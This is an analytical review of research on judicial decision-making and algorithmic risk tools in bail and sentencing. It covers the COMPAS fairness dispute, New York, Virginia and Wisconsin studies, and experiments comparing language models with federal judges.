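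*Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, is the most famous study of judicial error and probably the least reliable. It covers 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. Prisoners won about 65% of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the judges took a meal break. Many people concluded that hungry or tired judges keep prisoners locked up.

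Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions* (2011) that the order of cases wasn't random. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and usually heard prisoners without lawyers last. Those prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners who had lawyers. Danziger and colleagues responded that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation. In *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (2016), Andreas Glöckner showed by simulation that sensible scheduling could produce much of the drop in favourable rulings. Favourable rulings took longer, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before lunch would leave mostly refusals for the end of the session. Fatigue may affect judges, but Danziger's study is poor evidence that the effect is large.

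Some judges are more systematic than these findings suggest. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) tests whether small decision trees, short chains of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age, pending cases and earlier revocations, can reproduce the decisions of 21 judges in Harris County, Texas. For 17 of the judges, simple rules could determine at least 85% of decisions. The researchers then checked a sample of the unexplained decisions against hearing records and probable cause forms, which come from the start of a case, not from sentencing. Every decision in the sample involved a data or form error, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the judge had mentioned but the dataset lacked. Some apparent inconsistency in court data may therefore come from the data. The same problem affects any study that counts a judge's departure from an algorithm as the judge's mistake.

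### How well risk instruments predict

In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) reviewed 36 studies of tools that courts use to inform sentences. Sixteen of the studies had more than 500 participants and no author who had helped develop the tool. Their AUCs ranged from 0.57, which is not much better than the 0.5 of a coin toss, to 0.75. The LSI-R had the most evidence, with six studies and AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69.

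Several well-known tools have had little independent testing. Fazel and colleagues found only one large independent study of COMPAS, only developers' own studies of England's OASys, and no eligible study of Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders. Independent testing matters because small studies and those involving a tool's developers tended to report higher AUCs.

An AUC also doesn't show whether "high risk" means a 30% or a 70% chance of reoffending. A judge needs to know the tool's calibration for that, and only two of the 36 studies reported it. Both were studies of Static-99, a tool for sexual offenders, and in one the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as the researchers observed. Reports of false positive rates were also inadequate. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 large independent studies as having a high risk of bias. One common reason was that American researchers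 could see only one state's records, so someone who moved to another state and committed a robbery there would count as not having reoffended.

These figures show that the instruments beat chance, but not that they beat judges. Judges don't normally write down a probability of reoffending, so nobody has a comparable AUC for them. Researchers have tested volunteers instead. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), the article that prompted equivant's official response, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave people recruited online short descriptions of defendants. The volunteers' pooled predictions were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula that used only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

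Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the volunteers probably did well because they learned after each answer whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such feedback, and in later experiments without it, people did considerably worse. The volunteers also received only tidy, relevant facts, whereas a judge has to find them among police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments. So the experiments probably make human predictions look more accurate than they would be in court, although participants also missed anything useful they might have learned in a courtroom.

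### New York bail decisions

The strongest evidence that an algorithm can predict better than judges comes from bail, the decision whether to release someone before trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to train a model to predict who would fail to appear in court. The model consisted of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. Bail suited a comparison between the model and judges because New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court.

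The main difficulty in comparing algorithms with judges is that researchers can't observe whether the defendants a judge jailed would have come to court if released. Researchers can't safely assume that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, because the judge may have jailed them for reasons no database recorded, such as a boast in court about leaving the country. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem.

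Researchers can't observe whether jailed defendants would have missed court if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by comparing judges who had similar cases but differed in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and use the model to pick the ten riskiest for jail. That leaves 80, as many as the strict judge released, and the researchers know whether each of them missed court. If fewer of these 80 missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the model chose the extra ten to jail better than the strict judge did.

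For their headline estimates, the researchers re-ranked all defendants by predicted risk. This meant simulating the release of some people whom judges had jailed, and they tested different assumptions about what the judges might have seen in those people. With the same number of people in jail, crime (here mainly failing to appear in court) fell by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the number in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities. All of these results are simulated, and the largest figures are upper limits on what a court could expect.

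Judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released missed court. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences and jail low-risk people accused of serious ones. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, reduced crime more than the judges did. It had learned their general approach without their day-to-day inconsistency.

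Judges may have had different aims from the researchers, or seen things the data lacked. The economist Ashesh Rambachan allowed for both possibilities in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2022), which analysed New York judges one at a time. His test let each judge have any private information, and preferences that could vary with some characteristics of the defendant, such as race. He looked for misrankings, in which a judge released a group of defendants who missed court more often than the people the judge jailed could plausibly have done. If the two groups were alike in the characteristics that might affect the judge's preferences, neither preferences nor private information could explain the choice.

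At least 20% of the judges failed this test. More may have made mistakes, because a judge passes if their decisions might be defensible. The mistakes were concentrated among defendants with very high or very low risk, whom judges treated too much like other defendants.

Rambachan also simulated two kinds of automation. Using an algorithm only for the decisions in which judges made systematic mistakes was never worse than leaving every decision to the judges, and it improved a combined measure of missed court dates and detention by up to 20%. Replacing the judges completely had mixed results, and could make the same measure up to 25% worse, depending on how heavily one weighs detention against missed court dates. This weakens the argument that judges should be replaced because they make mistakes, since at least some human decisions were worth keeping even on a question as narrow as bail.

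Applying these figures to sentencing would be a mistake. Giving weight to the seriousness of the charge made New York bail judges' predictions worse, but a sentencing judge does it to decide what the offender deserves. An algorithm that treated this as an error at sentencing would remove part of the judge's job. Sentencing outcomes are also harder to interpret. Most prisoners are eventually released, so researchers can see whether they reoffend, but by then prison may have made them more or less dangerous, and researchers can't observe how someone who served four years would have behaved after two.

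The New York research also didn't test the kind of score that most courts have. In a Wisconsin experiment with a simpler bail score, the score's recommendations misclassified more people than the judges did.

### The COMPAS fairness dispute

An algorithm can be as accurate as a judge overall and still make mistakes that mostly harm one group. Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica argued that this was true of COMPAS in *Machine Bias* (2016). They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, where the scores were mainly used to decide on release before trial, and checked who had been charged with a new crime within two years. They counted a medium or high score as a flag.

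| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been flagged, and white defendants who reoffended were more likely than Black ones not to have been flagged. Northpointe replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016), by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, that a judge could have about the same confidence in a "high risk" flag whatever the defendant's race, as the last row shows.

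Both sides had their figures right. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why they could not both get what they wanted. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, s the share of those reoffenders whom the tool flags, and v the share of flagged people who reoffend. The tool correctly flags p × s of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − v)/v wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the people who don't reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

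false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

Suppose a tool catches the same share of reoffenders in two groups, say 60%, and the same share of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend, also 60%. If the two groups reoffend at different rates, the tool's false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders it flags, must differ between them.

| Out of 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
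|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

Programming cannot remove this conflict unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool never makes a mistake. A court could equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for Group A, but then two people with the same score would get different labels because of their group. If the groups were racial, this would invite a constitutional challenge in the United States.

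The proof also applies to judges' predictions, so it is not a reason to prefer judges to algorithms. The only difference is that nobody has tabulated judges' predictions. If judges jail people based on imperfect guesses, and the groups before them reoffend at different rates, they will also treat some group worse by some measure.

A more basic problem with the top row of ProPublica's table is that it counts criminal charges, not crimes. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, some of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. A tool trained on arrests would learn that difference, and it would look accurate in a study that checked it against arrests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which depend less on where the police patrol. This is another reason the evidence on bail is better than the evidence on sentencing.

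### Language models compared with federal judges

Risk instruments only predict, but language models can also apply law to facts. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), by Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, compares language models with 61 US federal judges, using the same materials from a civil case that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had earlier given the judges. In the case, a passenger is severely injured in a car driven by her friend. Her damages for pain and suffering come to $750,000 under Nebraska law, but Kansas law caps them at $250,000. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

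Which state's law applies depends on where the lawsuit is. Wyoming courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both friends lived. They created eight versions of the case by varying the court, the location of the accident, and whether the driver or the passenger was more likeable. Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 on each version 25 times and then tried other models.

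| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The two newest models made no errors by this measure, and GPT-5's opinions were also clear and accurate. GPT-4.1 was wrong half the time because it always applied the law of the friends' home state, which was right in South Dakota but wrong in Wyoming. This consistency creates a different danger, because if every court used GPT-4.1, there would be no disagreeing judge to alert lawyers and appeal courts to the mistake.

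The judges' 52% score understates their accuracy. They had 50 minutes and no clerks, and some mixed up where the passenger lived. More importantly, Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one correct answer, since it lets a court weigh several connections to each state. Averaged across the four versions for each court, the judges followed the law about 77% of the time under Wyoming's clear rule and 45% under South Dakota's standard. The fair comparison is between GPT-5 and the judges' 77%, and GPT-5 still did better.

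Many of the judges' departures from the law went in the same direction. The law required the cap in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in only 31%, apparently because they were reluctant to leave a badly injured woman with a third of what a court had said she was owed. Whether she was the more sympathetic party made no measurable difference, so their reluctance seems to reflect a view about justice more than favouritism.

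Sympathy did matter in an earlier experiment, in which Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 federal judges an appeal against a war crimes conviction. Some judges read that the defendant was remorseful and had worked for reconciliation, and others that he was unrepentant and mocked the tribunal. Neither description had any bearing on the legal question, but the judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the unrepentant man's conviction. Precedent had no reliable effect on their decisions. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) found the reverse with GPT-4o, which followed precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as law students had in the same exercise. In 12 of 14 repetitions with other models or settings, the results were also closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro's results were further from the judges' than GPT-4o's were.

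### Whether strict rule-following is a virtue in sentencing

Posner and Saran conclude that the models were probably worse judges because they resembled students, and nobody thinks students should replace professionals. This doesn't follow, because students who lack experience in running trials and assessing witnesses could still be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's charm on a point of law where it is irrelevant. It is harder to say whether judges are right to depart from the law when it produces an unjust result.

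Some sentencing errors are clear-cut. A judge may miscalculate a guideline range, overlook a statutory maximum or forget to credit the months an offender has already served, and the offender may spend extra time in prison as a result. Software that gets these things right every time is better at these tasks than a judge who sometimes gets them wrong.

But most sentencing is closer to South Dakota's standard than to Wyoming's rule. US federal law tells judges to impose a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to serve the purposes of punishment. To follow that instruction strictly, a judge has to decide what is necessary. A model that always chose the middle of the guideline range would be consistent, but it would not be following the law. Neither experiment tested this kind of decision.

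In the war crimes appeal, the models rightly ignored the defendant's remorse and efforts at reconciliation, which have no bearing on whether a conviction was legally sound. At sentencing, however, these are ordinary grounds for a shorter sentence. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, but the model still treated the defendant's good works as irrelevant to the outcome. That result is reassuring in an appeal against conviction, but a judge who treated the same facts as irrelevant at sentencing would be making an error of law.

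Posner and Saran also defend judges who bend rules, arguing that this spares the public absurd results and maintains confidence in the courts. They even treat New York bail judges who looked beyond the risk of flight as a normal part of the legal system. Their defence has some force when a legislature has set a harsh penalty without imagining the case before the court. But whether an offender benefits depends on the judge, and judges can also bend the law to be harsher. In the war crimes experiment, no judge mentioned sympathy in the written reasons. When judges soften a bad law without saying so, legislators get less evidence that it needs changing, and defendants before stricter judges continue to suffer under it. Software that applied the law literally would expose the problem, but it would also impose harsh sentences until legislators changed the law.

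Researchers could test much of this without agreeing on the correct sentence for any crime. They could give judges and models the same sentencing file and change one fact at a time. Genuine remorse or a minor role in the crime should usually shorten the sentence, while the offender's ethnicity or the result of a dice roll should not affect it.

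## Whether judges decide better with algorithmic advice

Even a tool that predicts well may not improve judges' decisions. Judges may already know what its score shows, may ignore it, or may care about something other than the risk it measures. Studies of judges at work can show whether such tools help in practice, and most of the good ones concern bail.

### When an override helps

Suppose a tool recommends detaining or releasing each of 100 defendants, and the judge overrides it in 30 cases. Because there are only two options, each override either corrects a mistake or creates one. The judge therefore does better than the tool only if more than half of the overrides correct mistakes, which here means at least 16 of the 30.

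| Wrong advice among the 30 overrides | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes created | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 21 | 58 |
| 12 | 12 | 18 | 64 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 70 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 80 |

The first row shows the result a judge could expect from overriding the tool at random, since the tool is wrong in 30% of cases. The judge in the second row has some skill at spotting bad advice but still does worse than the tool. A better tool is harder to improve on. If its advice were right in 85 of the 100 cases, a judge who overrode it 30 times could at best match the tool's accuracy, by catching all 15 mistakes.

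This arithmetic treats wrongful detention and wrongful release as equally bad. It also compares a judge who has the tool with the tool alone, but a court deciding whether to adopt the tool needs to know how judges do without it. A judge who gets 60 cases right unaided and 65 with advice has benefited, even though always following the advice would have got 70 right. Researchers have made both comparisons, which explains some of their apparent disagreements.

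### Virginia's tool in use

The best evidence about sentencing comes from Virginia, which introduced its points worksheet for nonviolent offenders statewide in July 2002. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2019) examined how judges used it. Offenders were eligible if they were convicted of a drug offence, larceny or fraud, the guidelines recommended jail or prison, and they had no current or past violent conviction. The rules excluded people who had sold large amounts of cocaine or faced a mandatory term. Court staff scored only about 70% of the offenders who appeared eligible, partly because they tended to skip the worksheet when a plea agreement had already fixed the sentence.

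If the score was low enough, the judge saw a ticked box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. The alternative could be probation or a shorter jail term for someone facing prison, and was a sentence without custody for someone facing jail.

Stevenson and Doleac first found that judges did use the tool. They compared people just above the cut-off with people just below it. The two groups had nearly the same records, so any sudden difference in their sentences probably came from the tick. People just above the cut-off were six percentage points more likely to be locked up. Their sentences were also about 1.75 months longer, when the average was just under 11 months, according to Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023).

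That comparison can't show whether the tool improved sentencing overall. To test this, Stevenson and Doleac used about 64,600 felony sentences from the two years before and the two years after the tool was introduced. They measured how outcomes changed for eligible offenders and subtracted the change for ineligible ones, such as burglars and robbers. If Virginia's courts had become harsher for some unrelated reason, the change would have affected both groups and the subtraction would have removed it.

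| Outcome | Estimated effect of the tool | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | +1.0 percentage point | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Length of sentence | +4% | 0 to +9% |
| New felony conviction within three years | +0.8 percentage points | −0.2 to +1.8 |

The intervals, calculated from the standard errors in the appendix, all include zero or come very close to it. They are consistent with, at most, small benefits of the kind Virginia wanted. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

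The legislature had expected the tool to keep people out of prison, and the worksheet could only recommend leniency. But judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a warning. In the 2019 analysis, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Judges had shifted prison time from low-scoring to high-scoring offenders without reducing the total.

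Virginia's separate instrument for sexual offences could only raise the top of the recommended range, yet after the state adopted it, people convicted of rape became five percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gave them some protection if they were lenient and the offender then committed another crime. This is a plausible explanation for the greater leniency, though sexual offences made up only 3% of the cases.

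### Why reoffending did not fall

Virginia's risk scores were only slightly informative, which limited how much crime judges could prevent by moving prison time towards people with higher scores. The tool had an AUC of 0.579, where a coin toss would get 0.5. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model with many more inputs, including race, and it reached only 0.591, so more sophisticated software would have helped judges very little. They think prediction was hard because the tool covered only people convicted of fairly similar, minor crimes.

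Judges also resisted the most important input. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more previous terms in custody added nine. The appendix compares offenders who had the same score, recommended sentence and judge:

| Offender | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 12% longer |

Many judges regard youth as a reason for leniency, so a judge who gives a lighter sentence to a 20-year-old with a high risk score has not necessarily misjudged the risk.

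Black offenders' longer sentences have no comparable justification. The difference hardly changed when Stevenson and Doleac also controlled for their own risk prediction, so recorded differences in risk don't explain it. But judges may not be solely responsible, because nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors had often negotiated the sentence that the judge approved.

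The tool doesn't seem to have widened the racial gap across the state, although the estimates can't rule out a moderate increase. But among the judges whose sentences changed most at the cut-off, sentences for Black offenders became about 17% longer relative to those for white offenders after the tool was introduced. Black offenders had higher scores on average, and the judges were also more lenient with high-scoring offenders who were white. This analysis was exploratory and identified those judges imprecisely, so the result is concerning but not firm.

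In the 2019 analysis, judges followed 44% of the recommendations for an alternative punishment. *Judging Risk*, by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, puts the figure at 42%. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, 38% of judges said they relied mainly on judicial experience, and one Virginia judge dismissed the tool by saying, "I also don't go to psychics." But a strong majority of the judges Garrett and Monahan surveyed said their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. That shortage explains some of the recommendations judges didn't follow, because a judge who agrees that someone is low-risk still can't send him to a treatment programme that doesn't exist.

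Judges also used the tool less over time. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk offenders who received an alternative fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. The Commission's 2025 figure of just under half is higher, but it is for a revised tool. Judges may have lost interest once the training and novelty wore off, or may have found the score uninformative.

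### If judges had always followed the recommendations

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had obeyed the tool. The answer depends on what obedience means, because the worksheet did not say what sentence to give people above the cut-off. The appendix tries four rules:

| Low-risk offenders | Everyone else | Change in incarceration | Change for under-23s relative to older offenders |
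|---|---|---|---|
| No custody | Actual sentence | −19 points | +12 points |
| No custody, or 12 months in jail if facing prison | Actual sentence | −7 points | +8 points |
| No custody, or 12 months in jail if facing prison | Average for their score and guidelines | +5 points | +11 points |
| No custody | Average for their score and guidelines | −7 points | +16 points |

The increase under the third rule is probably an artefact of averaging. If judges jail most people with a certain score and release a few, the average sentence for that score is above zero, so all of them go to jail under the rule.

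Young people fare worse than older offenders under every rule because fewer of them have low scores. Under the first rule, they still benefit, but less, since nobody serves longer than the judge actually ordered. They end up worse off than under the judges' actual sentences when the simulation also removes the leniency that judges had shown to young people with high scores. In theory, a legislature could therefore have cut incarceration substantially without sending more young people to jail, by making the recommendations for low-risk offenders binding and leaving judges free to be lenient with everyone else.

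The effect on racial disparity was less clear. Depending on the rule, Black offenders' chance of incarceration relative to white offenders' rose by as much as three points or fell by as much as two, and none of these changes was statistically significant at the 5% level. The simulations also don't estimate crime, so they don't show how many of the additional people released under the first rule would have reoffended during the time they would otherwise have been locked up.

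### A more favourable account of the same tool

Yi-Jen Ho, a management scholar at Tulane University, led another study of Virginia's nonviolent tool that reached a much more positive conclusion. The university's press release, *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), reports that the study covered more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. A recommendation made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average.

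These results conflict less with Stevenson and Doleac's than they seem to. Both studies found that judges became more lenient when the tool recommended leniency. Ho's figures cover the people who received that recommendation, while Stevenson and Doleac's overall estimate also includes those who didn't, who were punished more severely after courts adopted the tool. A court could therefore correctly report that low-risk offenders were serving less time even if its jails were as full as before.

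The findings on reoffending are harder to reconcile. About 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge accepted a recommendation for an alternative to incarceration, compared with 25.71% when the judge rejected it and incarcerated the offender. Ho concluded that following the advice reduces both incarceration and reoffending.

The comparison can't support that conclusion by itself, because judges chose whom to lock up. Suppose a judge jails a low-scoring thief because he has started using heroin again. The thief was already more likely than other low scorers to reoffend, whatever his sentence. If judges did this often, the same gap would suggest that they were good at spotting risks the worksheet had missed, which is nearly the opposite of Ho's conclusion.

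Ho's reading is right only if jail made people more likely to reoffend, perhaps because they lost their jobs or homes. Stevenson and Doleac's comparison at the cut-off is a better test of that, since it doesn't depend on whom judges picked out. People just above the cut-off received longer sentences but were eight percentage points less likely to be charged with a new felony within three years, and six points less likely within seven. Part of the difference is due to people having less opportunity to commit crimes while in jail, and the result wasn't statistically significant when the researchers counted convictions instead of charges. Still, it doesn't support the idea that jail caused the higher reoffending rate in Ho's figures.

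Ho also found that the recommendations reduced the gap between men's and women's sentences, which is surprising because being male counted against an offender on the worksheet. The two studies largely agree on race. When the tool recommended an alternative, judges refused it more often for Black offenders than for similar white ones, and the Black offenders' jail terms were about a month longer on average. Ho suggests asking judges to pause and reconsider when they depart from the advice. That might help if the cause is unconscious bias, but less if a prosecutor has already settled the sentence.

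### A randomised trial of bail advice

Virginia gave the tool to all its courts at once, so researchers had to estimate what would have happened without it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers could run a randomised trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from 1,891 first-arrest cases in the trial. The judge chose between cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before release, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine facts about the defendant's age and criminal history, along with a recommendation based partly on the score.

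The researchers also calculated the recommendation in the cases where the judge didn't see it. This shows how often the judge would have agreed with it anyway:

| Recommendation | Judge set cash bail without seeing it | Judge set cash bail after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

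The judge made the recommended decision in 70% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 75.5% after seeing it. Most of the agreement would have happened without the advice, so the second figure alone could make the judge seem to rely heavily on the software. As in Virginia, the advice affected who received the harsher decision more than how many people received it.

The researchers couldn't observe how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond (the selective labels problem). But randomisation let them estimate the *difference* in mistakes with and without the advice, because each half of the trial should contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 defendants, the judge gives a signature bond to 600 such people without the advice and 590 with it. Then about ten more people must have received cash bail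 needlessly when the judge had the advice, although the researchers can't identify them.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the advice made no statistically significant difference to the judge's mistakes, whether measured by missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. This isn't surprising, because the advice changed only about one decision in 18 on balance. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect. It found tentative evidence that the advice spared women unnecessarily harsh decisions and made the judge stricter with high-risk men.

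Following every recommendation would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, because it would have led to more needless cash bail and, for violent crime, significantly more mistakes overall. How much worse depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable only if one needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one mistaken release. For violent crime, it was enough for a needless cash bail to be 0.35 times as bad.

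The algorithm's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, recommending cash bail in 36% of cases. Some of their mistakes therefore came from the cut-off officials had set, which a county can change. The trial shows that Dane County shouldn't have adopted the recommendations as they stood, but not that the judge was better at ranking defendants by risk.

In the published version, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) report that a large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge. They had already announced that result in October 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models. Because they tested the model as a replacement, the result doesn't show whether a judge would decide better, on bail or on a sentence, after reading the model's advice.

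### The few judges who beat the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked whether judges' overrides improve on the algorithm. They studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city that had long used a risk tool. The law there allowed judges to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or commit a crime. A bail judge who released a risky 20-year-old out of mercy would have exceeded the law, unlike a sentencing judge who showed mercy.

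Some judges override a tool because they want to release more people, which doesn't by itself show how well they judge risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They had no outcomes for people the judge had detained, so they estimated these from similar defendants whom other judges had released. This method relies on the court having assigned cases more or less at random, which it did.

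On average, judges' overrides increased missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random, like the judge in the first row of the 100-case example. But one in ten judges beat the algorithm, so a skilled judge using a tool can do better than the tool alone.

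The skilled judges were similar to the others in age, experience, politics and leniency, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the tool about as often, and for defendants whose recorded characteristics were similar. They differed in how they used information the tool didn't have. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race.

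Less skilled judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable benefit. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this kind of noise ε, while a skilled judge's knowledge of a defendant's drug problem belongs to U. For most judges in this city, the noise reduced accuracy more than the extra information improved it.

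Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had the tool's advice with the algorithm alone. The same judges might have done even worse without any advice, so those findings don't show that the city would have been better off without the tool. The findings also don't contradict the Wisconsin trial. An overly harsh cut-off made the recommendations in Dane County look worse, and holding the release rate constant removes that effect.

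RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* reports that judges who usually followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely did, with no apparent difference in reoffending. If the two groups had similar cases, this suggests that the stricter judges detained many people against the tool's advice for little gain in safety. Judges who departed from the advice often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge.

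### Results across many studies

In *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Postconviction Placements, and Release* (2019), Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled evidence from 22 studies covering more than 1.4 million adolescents and adults. After courts and agencies adopted risk tools, the odds of detention or another restrictive placement fell by 37%, and the odds of reoffending fell by 15%. If 40% of people had previously been detained, a 37% fall in the odds would reduce that share to about 30%.

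That would be a substantial benefit, but neither result remained statistically significant after Viljoen and colleagues removed the studies with a high risk of bias. They rated the strength of the evidence as low. Many places adopt a risk tool as part of a wider effort to reduce their jail populations, so a simple before-and-after comparison mixes the tool's effect with the effects of everything else that changed.

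Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review concludes that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. An American Constitution Society brief (2018) found that reforms built around such tools had little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky or Virginia. Simulations like the one Kleinberg and colleagues ran with New York bail records predicted much larger effects, but they assumed that decisions would follow the algorithm's ranking.

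### Too much reliance or too little

The judges in these studies rejected a lot of advice, especially when it disagreed with their usual practice:

| Setting | Recommendation | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, sentencing | Alternative to ordinary incarceration | 56% |
| Wisconsin, bail | Cash bail | 48% |
| Wisconsin, bail | Signature bond | 11% |

The judges were clearly not rubber-stamping the software, but a judge can reject most recommendations and still rely too much on the rest. In Virginia, offenders just above and just below the cut-off posed almost the same risk, yet their sentences differed by nearly two months. A judge who understood how similar their risks were would have sentenced them almost alike, so the recommendation was influencing sentences more than the difference in scores justified.

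Judges may follow a recommendation partly because it protects them from blame, even when it adds no new information about the defendant. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a recommendation as a default that decision-makers are reluctant to depart from, for example because a judge doesn't want to have released someone officially labelled high-risk. The economist Alex Albright found evidence for a similar effect in Kentucky, where bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright attributes this to judges having less to fear from a mistake when they could put part of the blame on the recommendation.

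Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city relied too little on the algorithm in bail decisions. Their overrides made outcomes worse by the only standard the law allowed them to use. In Dane County, the judge was right to reject many of the algorithm's recommendations for cash bail.

The evidence doesn't show that judges rely too little on risk scores in sentencing overall. Virginia's tool was weak, treatment places were scarce, and leniency towards young offenders is a legitimate aim that the score doesn't account for. The racial disparities are harder to defend. Black offenders in Virginia received longer sentences than white offenders with the same scores, and Albright found that lenient recommendations in Kentucky widened the gap in bail decisions between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Judges in both states had discretion to correct the software's mistakes, and at least some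 of them seem to have used it to treat white defendants more leniently.

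## Courts where software recommends the sentence

Some courts in China, Malaysia and Taiwan already use software that suggests a sentence or shows the judge what courts usually impose. No known randomised trial like Wisconsin's has tested any of these systems. The evidence comes from official statistics, one set of prosecutors' records, interviews and a few reported judgments.

### Shanghai's 206 system

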